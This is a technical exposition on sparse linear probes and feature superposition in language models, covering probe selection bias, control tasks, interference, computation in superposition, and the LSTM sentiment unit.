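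Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of neurons a probe could use from 256 down to one. For each feature, they took the highest held-out F1 score across the layers, then averaged the scores within each group of features. Larger Pythia models needed fewer neurons for programming languages and for facts about people. Model size made little difference for parts of speech and two-word phrases, and the smallest models seemed to have the sparsest representations of some of the simplest properties of text.

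They suggest two processes that could explain this mixture. Larger models may learn rarer features and give some of them their own neurons, which reduces the *k* that a probe needs. But larger models may also divide a broad feature into narrower ones. For words in capital letters, a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and emphasis in online posts. A probe for "all capitals" would then need several neurons, even though each has a clear meaning.

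### Log loss and the kink

The F1 score depends only on which side of the threshold each readout falls, so it can't improve once the probe separates the classes perfectly. Log loss, the average logistic loss per example, also depends on how far the readouts are from the threshold. If every positive example has a readout of 2 and every negative one has −2, the F1 score is 1 and the log loss is 0.127. If the readouts are 6 and −6, the F1 score is still 1 but the log loss falls to 0.0025.

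Gurnee and colleagues argue that a small gap between the highest readout without the feature and the lowest readout with it will make later computations that use the feature noisy. A network might therefore use more neurons for a feature than a probe needs to classify it.

To estimate how many, they measured held-out log loss for two-word phrases in early layers of the Pythia model with one billion parameters. The loss initially followed a power law,

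$$L(k)\approx a\,k^{-\beta}$$

so each doubling of *k* multiplied it by the same factor, $2^{-\beta}$. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. At some value of *k* the line ended in a kink, after which extra neurons brought no further improvement.

Gurnee and colleagues say the kink plausibly indicates the "true" number of neurons that represent a phrase, but they call the measurement a rough approximation. They found the same pattern after replacing the neurons with random combinations of neurons, although the loss was generally higher. Random combinations have no special connection to the phrase, so a kink alone is not evidence that the network uses a particular small set of coordinates. The kink's position may also depend partly on other things, such as the amount of training data.

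Log loss can also fall when extra coordinates add no information. Suppose the probe has a penalty on its squared weights and four coordinates are exact copies of one another. Using one copy with weight $w$ gives a penalty of $w^2$. Using all four with weight $w/2$ gives the same penalty, because $4(w/2)^2=w^2$, but doubles the readout, which can lower the log loss.

The number of neurons needed also depends on the task. Distinguishing a phrase from everything else in ordinary text would be harder than distinguishing it only from phrases that share one of its words, and might require more neurons.

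### True and false statements

Gurnee and colleagues got a very different curve when they looked for a neuron that detects falsehood, using a dataset of factual sentences with true and false completions. Sparse probes did poorly, and accuracy kept rising until about *k* = 1,024, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They think the probe was probably detecting a pattern of confusion that follows an unexpected completion, rather than truth or falsehood.

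The 1,024 figure is hard to interpret because their mean-difference filter also left 1,024 neurons per layer. If they used the filter here too, the curve may have stopped rising only because no neurons were left to add. The result is still good evidence against a single falsehood neuron in these models, but it doesn't show how many neurons carry the signal.

Sparse probes also did poorly on word prefixes and suffixes, while dense probes were fairly accurate. Gurnee and colleagues suggest a different explanation for this result. A prefix or suffix is a property of a single token, so the token's initial vector already contains the information and a dedicated neuron would add little.

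### How selection makes noise look informative

A sweep can produce a rising curve on the training data even when no coordinate contains any information. Suppose that a layer has 10,000 coordinates of pure noise, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that there are 100 positive and 100 negative examples. For any one coordinate, the difference between the two class averages has a standard error of

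$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{100}}\approx 0.14$$

For a coordinate chosen in advance, a difference of at least four standard errors has a probability of about 1 in 16,000. But the largest difference among 10,000 coordinates is typically about that size, or 0.57 standard deviations. A 1-sparse probe on that coordinate classifies about 61% of the training examples correctly, and a probe on the eight coordinates with the largest differences classifies about 76% correctly. Both probes classify only half of new examples correctly.

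More data reduces the effect. With 20,000 examples instead of 200, the largest difference would be only about 0.06 standard deviations.

Testing on held-out examples removes this bias, but choosing the best *k* or layer by its test score introduces a smaller bias of the same kind. Gurnee and colleagues report the highest held-out score across layers, and their models have 6 to 32 layers, so the larger models generally had more chances to get a high score by luck. The bias is probably small with thousands of examples, but choosing *k* and the layer on a separate validation set avoids it.

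### Controls for a claim of sparsity

A held-out score also needs a baseline, and the simplest is a probe on *k* random coordinates from the same layer. As the Pythia results showed, a probe on eight random neurons can achieve a fairly high F1 score, so the selected neurons should be judged only by how much they improve on the random baseline.

The best few coordinates will usually predict a feature better than random ones in any coordinate system, so this result doesn't show that the network's own axes are special. To test whether they are, a researcher can randomly rotate the activations and repeat the selection and fitting. If the best *k* rotated coordinates do as well as the best *k* original ones, the original axes have no advantage.

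Gurnee and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the two-word phrases. They multiplied the activations by a random matrix, which mixes the neurons much as a rotation does. The best individual neurons predicted the phrases better than the best mixtures. For their main sweep they used a different baseline, a probe on *k* random directions with no selection. A gap between the selected neurons and that baseline could come from the axes, the selection or both.

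Shuffling the labels tests whether the whole procedure can find a pattern where there is none. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes models for geographical knowledge, shuffles the targets ten times and averages the results. For quantities, it reports the proportion of the control error that the real probe removes:

$$1-\frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the shuffled task}}$$

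The researcher should shuffle the labels before selecting the sparse probe's coordinates, since otherwise the control leaves out the effect of selection. A score clearly above chance on held-out examples then suggests that information has leaked from the test set.

### Control tasks

A probe may have learned only which words tend to have which label, and shuffling the labels can't detect this. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for it with a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and uses that label every time the word occurs. A probe can do well on unseen sentences in this task only by recognising words whose labels it has memorised. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

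They tested this on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, with probes for parts of speech:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer is far better at memorising arbitrary labels. Limiting the linear probe to ten directions made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. This differs from limiting the number of coordinates, since each direction can combine all of them, but Gurnee and colleagues expect a similar benefit from sparse probes because such probes have so little capacity to memorise.

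Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to identify, which helps with both the real task and the control task.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that success on a control task doesn't have to come from the probe alone, since the model's activations may already contain the information the task needs. The paper's prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on a part-of-speech control task. That result would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

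The same difficulty affects a more recent result from *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which probed 25 language models for each word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", and for its grammatical form, such as past tense. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for grammatical form but close to zero for the base form, even in early layers where accuracy was high. Li and Subramani attribute the high accuracy mostly to surface correlations. But predicting the base form and solving the control task both depend on recognising the word, so the low selectivity doesn't mean that the activations lack information about the word's identity.

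A control task is most useful when it isolates the specific shortcut a researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can use position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so any advantage over it must come from something other than position. All 50 main probes did better than this second control.

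### Redundant coordinates and unstable choices

Even when *k* is right, the choice of coordinates may be arbitrary. Suppose two neurons each equal the feature plus a little independent noise. A 1-sparse probe can use either with almost the same accuracy, and chance differences in the training sample determine which one it selects. A researcher who treated the selected neuron as *the* neuron for the feature might therefore reach a different conclusion with a different sample of text.

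Ablating one neuron may have little effect if another carries the same information. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that predicted people's gender and occupation, and whether they were alive, but ablating these neurons individually had very little effect on the model's ability to answer questions about those facts. They suggest that other neurons may have carried the same information, or that the model had computed the facts earlier.

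A researcher can test how stable a selection is by repeating it on many random halves of the training data and counting how often each coordinate appears. Stability selection keeps only the coordinates that appear in more than a set proportion of these samples. A coordinate that appears in 95% of them is unlikely to be an accident of one sample. But if two neurons are nearly identical, each may appear in only about half of the samples, and a cutoff of 60% would reject both even though one or the other appears every time. It therefore helps to group highly correlated coordinates and count how often any member of the group appears.

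Resampling can still miss a redundant coordinate that is consistently slightly worse than another. Gurnee and colleagues recommend iterative pruning for this, in which the researcher removes the selected coordinates, fits a new probe to the rest, and repeats. If eight neurons are copies of one another, performance in a sweep over *k* levels off at *k* = 1, but repeated removal finds all eight.

Deciding when to stop is harder. Later probes may rely on related properties instead of the feature itself, and they may still score well above chance because even random neurons contain some information. It is reasonable to stop when the best remaining coordinates do no better than the best coordinates of a random rotation of the remaining data.

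## When a readout is clean enough for later blocks to use

A probe with the right coordinates can predict a feature well on new text and still produce a number that the network could not easily use. The probe only has to put examples on the right side of a threshold. But a later attention or MLP block may copy the readout to another token, add it to other readouts or multiply it by another readout, and any error in its value carries into the result.

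### Signal, interference and noise

To see where the errors come from, write the activation vector as a sum of features plus a remainder:

$$x=\sum_j f_j\,u_j+\eta$$

Here $f_j$ is the strength of feature *j*, $u_j$ is the direction in which the network writes it, and $\eta$ is whatever the features don't account for. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, split the readout for feature *i* into three terms. Leaving out the constant *b*, they are

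$$w\cdot x=\underbrace{(w\cdot u_i)\,f_i}_{\text{signal}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\ne i}(w\cdot u_j)\,f_j}_{\text{interference}}+\underbrace{w\cdot\eta}_{\text{noise}}$$

A readout is clean if its lowest value with the feature present exceeds its highest value with the feature absent, and if it changes little when other features appear or disappear. Multiplying *w* by ten makes the gap between these two values ten times wider without making the readout cleaner, so it helps to first rescale the readout to average 0 without the feature and 1 with it.

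Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, cover both conditions with one error bound, ε. The readout must stay within ε of the feature's true value, 0 or 1, on every input. If ε is 0.1, the gap between the classes is at least 0.8 and the readout varies by at most 0.2 within each class.

This is stricter than linear separability, which only requires every positive example to have a higher readout than every negative one. The difference matters when a neuron combines two features. For example, two readouts might each be between 0 and 0.9 when their feature is absent and between 1 and 5 when it is present. Each readout separates its classes perfectly, but their sum can be as low as 2 when both features are present and as high as 5.9 when only one is, so a neuron that adds them can't detect the pair. If both readouts are instead within ε of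 0 (absent) or 1 (present), the sum is above 2 − 2ε with both features and below 1 + 2ε otherwise, and a threshold at 1.5 works whenever ε is below 0.25. Hänni and colleagues prove the stronger result that for some pairs of linearly separable features, no MLP layer can make "both are present" linearly separable.

On real text, one mislabelled example can close the gap between the positive and negative readouts, so a researcher may prefer to compare the 1st percentile of the positive readouts with the 99th percentile of the negative ones. Checking the second condition takes more labels. For "social security", one could check whether the readouts shift between news articles, legal documents and online posts.

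Some features are unlikely to have a clean readout. Gurnee and colleagues contrast detecting a two-word phrase with detecting the language of a text. A neuron needs only two pieces of information to detect "social security", which can produce a sharp boundary. To recognise French, a model may have to add up many small pieces of evidence, and it may represent the result as a probability rather than a yes or no. Interference damages such graded quantities more, because a small value of one feature can look the same as a large value of another that overlaps with it.

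### Interference with the feature absent and with it present

Other features can disturb a readout in two ways, which Gurnee and colleagues call alternating and simultaneous interference. In alternating interference, the feature being read is absent, but other features can raise the readout enough that it seems present. In simultaneous interference, the feature is present, and other features can push the readout above or below its usual value.

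A network can arguably use a readout more easily when it only has to separate high values from low ones, because a GELU does this well. A single GELU can't treat medium and high values alike while still separating both from low ones.

The second kind is also much less common when features are rare. If two independent features each occur on 1% of tokens, exactly one of them is present on 1.98% of tokens and both on only 0.01%. Gurnee and colleagues note that small trained models seem to tolerate a lot of alternating interference but tend not to give overlapping directions to features that often occur together. Two-word phrases are an extreme case because only one can end at any given token, so the second kind never occurs between them.

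### A feature spread over three neurons

Several neurons together can give a clean readout even when none of them does so alone. In a small example, each feature adds 1 to each of three neurons, and any two features share at most one neuron. The readout for a feature is the sum of its three neurons' values.

This arrangement can represent many features. Any two neurons can appear together in only one feature's trio, so *n* neurons can hold at most *n*(*n* − 1)/6 features. The limit is 12 features for 9 neurons and about 45 million for the 16,384 neurons in a layer of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. With 12 features on 9 neurons, each neuron belongs to four trios, so you can't tell from its activation alone which of the four features is present.

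The sum is at least 3 when the feature is present. If the feature is absent and *s* others are present, each of them adds at most 1, so the sum is at most *s*. A threshold can therefore separate the two cases as long as *s* < 3. More generally, if each feature uses *k* neurons and shares at most *r* of them with any other feature, a threshold works as long as *s* · *r* < *k*.

A later neuron that computes ReLU(sum − 2) outputs 1 for the feature alone and 0 for up to two other features. This deals with interference when the feature is absent, but not when it is present. With the feature and two others, the sum can reach 5 and the output 3. A second neuron can correct this by subtracting ReLU(sum − 3):

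| Feature | Others present | Sum | ReLU(sum − 2) | ReLU(sum − 2) − ReLU(sum − 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absent | 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Absent | 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Present | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Present | 1 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Present | 2 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 3 | 1 |

The correction fails when the feature is absent but three other features each activate a different one of its three neurons. All three neurons are then at 1, as they would be if the feature were present, so no calculation on those neurons can separate the two cases.

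More neurons per feature make the readout cleaner. Dividing the sum by *k* gives a readout of 1 for the feature alone, and *s* other features change it by at most *s* · *r*/*k*. With *r* = 1 and two other features, the error can reach 0.67 with three neurons per feature but only 0.1 with twenty.

Trained networks can learn such corrections. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute values of more features than it had hidden neurons. Shi and colleagues describe one pattern in which a feature wrongly activates an unrelated output, a second neuron inhibits that output, and a final ReLU removes any negative remainder.

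### What MLP and attention blocks can do with a readout

In a transformer, one MLP neuron can read another only through the residual stream. To compute the sum in the example, the later neuron's row of $W_{fc}$ must give equal weight to the directions that the three neurons write and no weight to the directions that other neurons write. There are about four times as many neurons as stream dimensions, so the row usually can't do this exactly, and the stream adds some interference of its own.

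An MLP neuron can then apply a threshold, as in the ReLU example. GELU is smoother, but with input weights ten times larger and output weights ten times smaller, it is very close to ReLU except near the threshold.

An attention head can't apply a threshold to what it copies. It multiplies the stream by the linear maps $W_V$ and $W_O$, so any interference along the directions it reads is copied along with the signal. Averaging over tokens makes this worse. If a head splits its attention equally between a token with the feature, where the sum is 3, and a token where the sum is 0, it delivers 1.5. If it gives all its attention to a token with two interfering features, where the sum is 2, it delivers 2. A threshold between 2 and 3 would classify each token correctly at the source, but no threshold at the destination can accept 1.5 and reject 2.

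Shi and colleagues give an example in which a threshold makes an even larger difference. Two independent features, each either 0 or 1, share one dimension, which holds $x=f_1-f_2$. ReLU(*x*) recovers $f_1$ exactly unless both features are present, so if each occurs 1% of the time, it explains 99% of the variance in $f_1$. The best linear estimate explains only half, however rare the features are, because it can't remove the −1 that appears when the second feature occurs alone. A probe that only classifies examples would still do well because it applies a threshold to *x*, but an attention head would copy the −1.

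Attention also uses readouts to choose which tokens to copy from. Apart from a scaling factor, the score that token *i* gives to token *j* is

$$(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the two matrices that compare the streams. In the simplest case, this multiplies one readout at *i* by one readout at *j*. An error in the second readout moves attention towards or away from token *j*. An error in the first changes all of the token's scores by the same factor, which makes its attention more or less concentrated.

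The head then applies a softmax to the scores, so the ratio of two tokens' attention weights is *e* to the power of the difference in their scores. If a matching token scores 10 and a token with some interference scores 2, the matching token gets about 3,000 times as much attention. The softmax suppresses interference well when there is a strong match. Without a strong match, the token that scores 2 gets about seven times as much attention as a token that scores 0, purely because of interference.

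### Normalisation before each block

Blocks normalise the residual stream before they read it. In its simplest form, leaving out the learned scale factors, normalisation divides the stream by the typical size of its entries:

$$\gamma(h)=\frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}h_j^2}}$$

Normalisation divides each readout by the typical size of the stream's entries, so every readout depends on everything else in the stream. Suppose a readout before normalisation is 3 with the feature present and at most 2 without it, and the next neuron has a threshold of 2. If the typical size is 1, the neuron detects the feature. At a token where the typical size is 2, normalisation reduces the readout to 1.5, and the neuron misses the feature.

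To find out whether the next block could use a readout, a researcher should therefore fit and test the probe on the normalised stream. Normalisation may remove a clear gap in the raw stream's readout, or create one by cancelling differences in overall size. It also complicates interventions, because changing one large coordinate rescales all the others.

### The direction written and the direction read

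The best weights for predicting a feature usually differ from the direction in which the network writes it. For example, suppose the network writes feature $f_1$ along $u_1=(1,0)$ and feature $f_2$ along $u_2=(0.6,0.8)$. A probe with weights (1, 0) outputs $f_1+0.6f_2$, while one with weights (1, −0.75) outputs exactly $f_1$ because its weights are at right angles to $u_2$. The second coordinate is a suppressor variable, which the probe uses only to cancel $f_2$.

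Cancelling interference has a cost. If each coordinate also contains independent noise, the weights (1, −0.75) increase the variance of the noise in the readout by 56%. The best weights balance the two sources of error. For squared error, and a feature that is uncorrelated with everything else in the activations, they are

$$w=\sigma_i^2\,\Sigma^{-1}u_i$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the feature and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The weights point along $u_i$ only in special cases, such as when the activations vary equally in all directions.

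Multiplying both sides by Σ recovers the written direction up to a constant. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) recommended this for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The multiplication is equivalent to computing the covariance between each coordinate and the probe's output, the remedy for suppressor variables that Wilming and colleagues examined.

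If the other features are equally common in positive and negative examples, the mean difference also estimates the written direction, so ranking by it selects the coordinates the network writes the feature to. Ranking by the weights of a larger probe can also select suppressors.

### Computing in superposition

A clean readout shows that the activations represent a feature, but the network also has to compute new features from the ones it has. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024) posed the problem of doing this with fewer neurons than outputs, as Adler and Shavit acknowledge in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024). The standard test case is to compute, for every pair of yes-or-no features, whether both are present. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, each computing ReLU($f_1+f_2-1$), which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

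Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a constant of −1, so it activates when at least two features in its subset are present. The average of all the neurons connected to both A and B then shows whether both features are present. For example, suppose there are ten such neurons, and one is also connected to feature C. If A and B are present, the average is 1. If C is present as well, that neuron outputs 2 and the average is 1.1. If only A and C are present, the same neuron outputs 1 and the average is 0.1. The errors stay small because few features are present at once and few neurons connect to any particular three features.

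For a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons this requires grows only as a power of the logarithm of the total number of features. If the features are already in superposition when they reach the layer, the number of neurons grows roughly as the square root of the total number of features. These results describe growth as the number of features becomes very large. Shi and colleagues point out that the logarithmic factor alone, $(\log_2 m)^8$, is about 25 billion for a million features, so the formula doesn't give a practical estimate for a real layer.

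Errors would build up if a network repeated such steps, so Hänni and colleagues alternate them with error-correcting layers that bring each readout back towards 0 or 1, much like the subtraction in the three-neuron example. They cite weak evidence for something similar in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, where small changes to an activation vector often have little effect on the output.

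Adler and Shavit show that storing features takes far less space than computing them. If only a few features are present at a time, the number of readable features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. But a network that can be set up to compute any chosen list of features needs enough weights to specify the list. A million outputs can be ordered in about $2^{18{,}500{,}000}$ ways, so specifying one order takes about 18.5 million bits. If the network has one square weight matrix with 8 bits per weight, it must be at least 1,520 neurons wide. In general, the limit on the number of such outputs grows slightly more slowly than the square of the width. This limit applies to networks that must be able to compute any list, so it doesn't rule out a smaller network, such as the one Hänni and colleagues construct, for one particular list.

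Shi and colleagues report a result by Garg and colleagues (2026) on how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear map to recover every feature within a set error. The required width grows nearly with the square of the number of features present at once. Methods that search for the few features behind each activation vector need a width that grows only in proportion to that number, but no single neuron or attention head performs such a search.

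These constructions show what a network could do, but training may not find them. Shi and colleagues review a series of experiments on a network with 50 neurons trained to output ReLU($f_i$) for each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that this network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an unintended linear mixing of the features in the task. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

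Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the task without mixing. When they penalised squared errors, it handled half the features and dropped the others. When they used the fourth power of the errors instead, which penalises dropping a feature more heavily, it learned a shared code in which each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. In every pair of features they tested, moving the first feature's activation pattern to the second feature's neurons made the second feature's output the strongest. So training can produce a sparse distributed code, depending on the loss.

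### Do linear interfaces force linear features?

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that linear probes succeed because of the transformer's architecture. An attention head's value path is linear, and so is the unembedding, the final matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. They conclude that any feature the network reads through either of these must lie in the same subspace in every context.

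The proof starts from the assumption that some fixed combination of the interface's outputs gives the feature's value in every context. This combination is a linear function of the stream $h$, so it equals $w\cdot h$ for some fixed $w$. Two contexts with the same feature value must then have the same $w\cdot h$, so their stream vectors can differ only at right angles to $w$.

The theorem assumes most of what it concludes. It applies to features that a linear map can recover, so it doesn't show that the features a network uses are of this kind. It also requires the readout to be exactly the same whenever the feature has the same value, with no interference or noise. The vector *w* gives the direction for reading the feature, which may differ from the direction in which the network writes it, as the earlier example showed.

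Saurez and colleagues also claim that the vector for a token such as "France" points along the direction of the corresponding feature. This is a stronger claim than a shared readout, which doesn't constrain the rest of the vector. In the language model LLaMA3-8B, they compared words for countries, animals, cartoon characters and emotions with sentences that implied them. In 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset, the word's vector was more similar to those of sentences about its own class than to those of sentences about other classes. This is evidence that the directions are similar, but not that they are identical.

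To test a nonlinear reader, they also trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97 and replaced its unembedding with an MLP. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. A nonlinear reader therefore lets a network use features that a linear probe can't find. The linear probe also succeeded in some runs, when the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle.

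Ordinary transformers can also read features nonlinearly. A single MLP neuron starts with a linear readout of the normalised stream, but a whole MLP block can combine many neurons to recover a feature that has no linear readout. Query-key scores multiply two readouts, and Saurez and colleagues say that features used this way may not follow their theorem. The argument also doesn't establish sparsity, since a fixed direction can involve every coordinate in the stream.

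### Testing whether the network uses the readout

Later blocks may not use a readout even if it is clean. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights makes every pairwise combination of its input features linearly readable. A probe could therefore detect "A and B are both present" in a network that never learned to compute it. They suggest this may explain why probes on language models can detect arbitrary combinations of features, such as "exactly one of A and B is true".

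To test whether later blocks use a feature, one can compare it with their weights. The dot product of a neuron's input weights and the written direction $u_i$ gives the feature's direct effect on that neuron, ignoring normalisation. If this product is large, the feature affects the neuron, but other features may affect it just as much. If the neuron's input weights also point in nearly the same direction as the probe's weights, the neuron isolates the feature much as the probe does. One can make the same comparisons for attention heads with $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$.

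Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so 0.3 would be far above chance. But trained models use some directions much more than others, so the directions of unrelated features are a stricter baseline than random ones. The weights also show only that the neuron could respond to the feature, which may still be too weak on actual text to bring the neuron above its threshold.

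Ablation tests whether the network's behaviour depends on the readout. The researcher replaces the selected coordinates with zero or their average values and measures how the predictions change. Later work has done this with neurons that detect French. Since a coordinate usually carries several features, the researcher should also check text without the feature and ablate other coordinates of similar size. If the predictions don't change, the network may still use the selected coordinates, because redundant ones may make up for their removal.

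A researcher can also remove a single direction instead of whole coordinates, but the choice of direction matters. In the two-feature example, subtracting $(w\cdot x)\,u_1$ removes the first feature and leaves the second unchanged. Removing the component of *x* along the probe's weights instead leaves $(0.6f_1+f_2)\,u_2$. The probe no longer detects the first feature, but later blocks now receive a false signal for the second. Any change in behaviour could come from that signal rather than from the loss of the first feature.

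Patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. One could run the model on a sentence containing "social security", record the selected neurons at "security", and insert those values at "security" in a sentence containing "national security". If the model's predictions change as though the text contained "social security", then those neurons are enough to convey the feature in that context, whereas ablation can only show that the network needs them. Patching also uses values that the network produces, though it may not produce them alongside the second sentence's other activations. Researchers have used related interventions to change a game-playing model's representation of the board and see whether its predicted moves change to match.

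The result depends on which behaviour the researcher measures. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLP blocks of the language model Gemma-2-2B with transcoders, which are trained to reproduce each block's output from a small number of active latents. They then identified which latents contributed to a probe's score for toxic language and which contributed to the predicted next token. Ablating the latents that contributed only to the probe's score reduced its average from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any predicted token. Ablating those that contributed only to the predicted token changed every prediction and barely affected the score.

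Palit and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms detect the concept and produce the output. But their two groups of latents exclude those that contributed to both, and ablating these shared latents reduced the probe's score by 66 and changed 38% of the predicted tokens. For a truthfulness probe, ablating the shared latents changed 67% of the tokens, and ablating even the probe-specific latents changed 25%. The test also counts only changes to the most likely next token, so it would miss a toxicity feature that shifts the probabilities slightly or affects a word several tokens later.

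## Sentiment and grammar in early language models

Some of the best-known early evidence that a language model can represent a property in a single coordinate came from recurrent networks, which were common before transformers. A recurrent network reads a text one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it in a vector. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a single-layer recurrent network, whose summary vector had 4,096 entries, or units, on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. They trained it only to predict the next byte, which in English is usually the next character, and gave it no sentiment labels.

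### The sentiment unit

After training the network, Radford and colleagues ran it on labelled reviews, recorded the vector at the end of each one, and trained a logistic regression on these vectors to predict whether the review was positive. They used an L1 penalty because it worked better than a squared penalty when labelled examples were scarce, as one would expect if most units had little to do with sentiment. One unit contributed much more to the classifier than the others.

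A simple threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, while a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the network had kept.

Radford and colleagues also tested whether the sentiment unit affects the text the network generates. They fixed the unit at 1 or −1 at every step as the network generated reviews. With the unit at 1, the reviews were positive, and with it at −1, they all contained negative sentences. Some of the negative reviews also contained positive sentences, possibly because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The paper gives examples of the generated text but no success rate, so the test shows that the unit affects the output but not how strongly.

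They suggest that the design of the network may explain why sentiment lined up with one unit. The network is a variant of the LSTM (long short-term memory), which updates its vector *c* at each step by

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each unit has its own value in $f_t$, between 0 and 1, which determines how much of its previous value it keeps. A unit whose value stays near 1 can carry sentiment across a whole sentence while other units change with every character. Rotating the vector would mix units that keep their contents for different lengths of time, so the LSTM has a privileged basis, as MLP neurons do.

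### How much sentiment remains without the unit

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, questioned whether the sentiment unit was as important as it seemed. They trained classifiers on all of the original network's units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on four sets of reviews.

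| Units used | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the unit lowers accuracy by less than 0.7 percentage points on every dataset. Using only that unit lowers accuracy by about 3 points on the three sets of short reviews and by less than 1 point on IMDB. The original comparison used IMDB, where the unit alone comes closest to matching the full representation.

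Donnelly and Roegiest then trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them beat the sentiment unit alone. A random set of 100 units includes the sentiment unit only about 2.4% of the time, so the other units must carry a good deal of information about sentiment.

This contradicts the claim that nearly all of the information is in one unit, but the unit is still unusual. It took about 100 random units to match it, and when Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network from scratch, one strongly predictive unit appeared again, with its sign reversed. That one unit is almost enough to predict sentiment, but the other units carry enough of the same information that a classifier can do without it.

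The experiment also leaves open whether the network needs the unit to represent sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's input only after the network had processed the review. At every step, the LSTM updates each unit using the previous outputs of all the units, so the others may have got some of their sentiment information from the removed unit. Testing this would require switching the unit off while the network processes the review.

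Another of their experiments shows that the final vector depends heavily on the sentiment of the most recent text, which may differ from the reviewer's overall opinion. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test review reduced the accuracy of the classifier with all units from 91.76% to 52.17%, and adding "Terrible" reduced it to 72.16%. One extra word had little effect on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced accuracy to between 50% and 53%. When they averaged the vectors over the whole review instead of taking the last one, an extra word made almost no difference. These results fit Radford and colleagues' description of the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment.

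*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, a later paper on transformers, reports that a single direction captures most of the sentiment feature across a range of models and tasks, and that intervening on this direction affects the models' behaviour. The direction may combine every coordinate, so a sparse probe might not find it.

### Grammar in translation models

Sentiment has two values, but grammar involves dozens of categories, and researchers wanted to know which of them a network concentrates in a few coordinates. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, studied LSTM networks trained for translation and for language modelling. They trained a classifier to predict each word's part of speech from all the units at once, and added both an L1 and an L2 penalty to its loss:

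$$\lambda_1\sum_j|w_j|+\lambda_2\sum_j w_j^2$$

The combination of L1 and L2 penalties is called the elastic net. The L2 term matters when several units carry the same information. If two units are nearly identical and the classifier needs a total weight of 1, the L1 penalty is 1 however the classifier divides the weight, so a small chance difference between the units can decide which one gets it. The L2 penalty is 1 if one unit has all the weight but only 0.5 if they share it equally. The elastic net therefore tends to keep similar units together, while the L1 term still removes irrelevant ones.

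Dalvi and colleagues ranked the units by the size of their weights and counted how many were needed to reach 25% of the total weight for each category. Months of the year needed only a couple of units, full stops fewer than ten, and nouns, verbs and adjectives several dozen. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applied the same approach to pretrained transformers and again found some categories, such as interjections, localised in a few coordinates and others spread over many.

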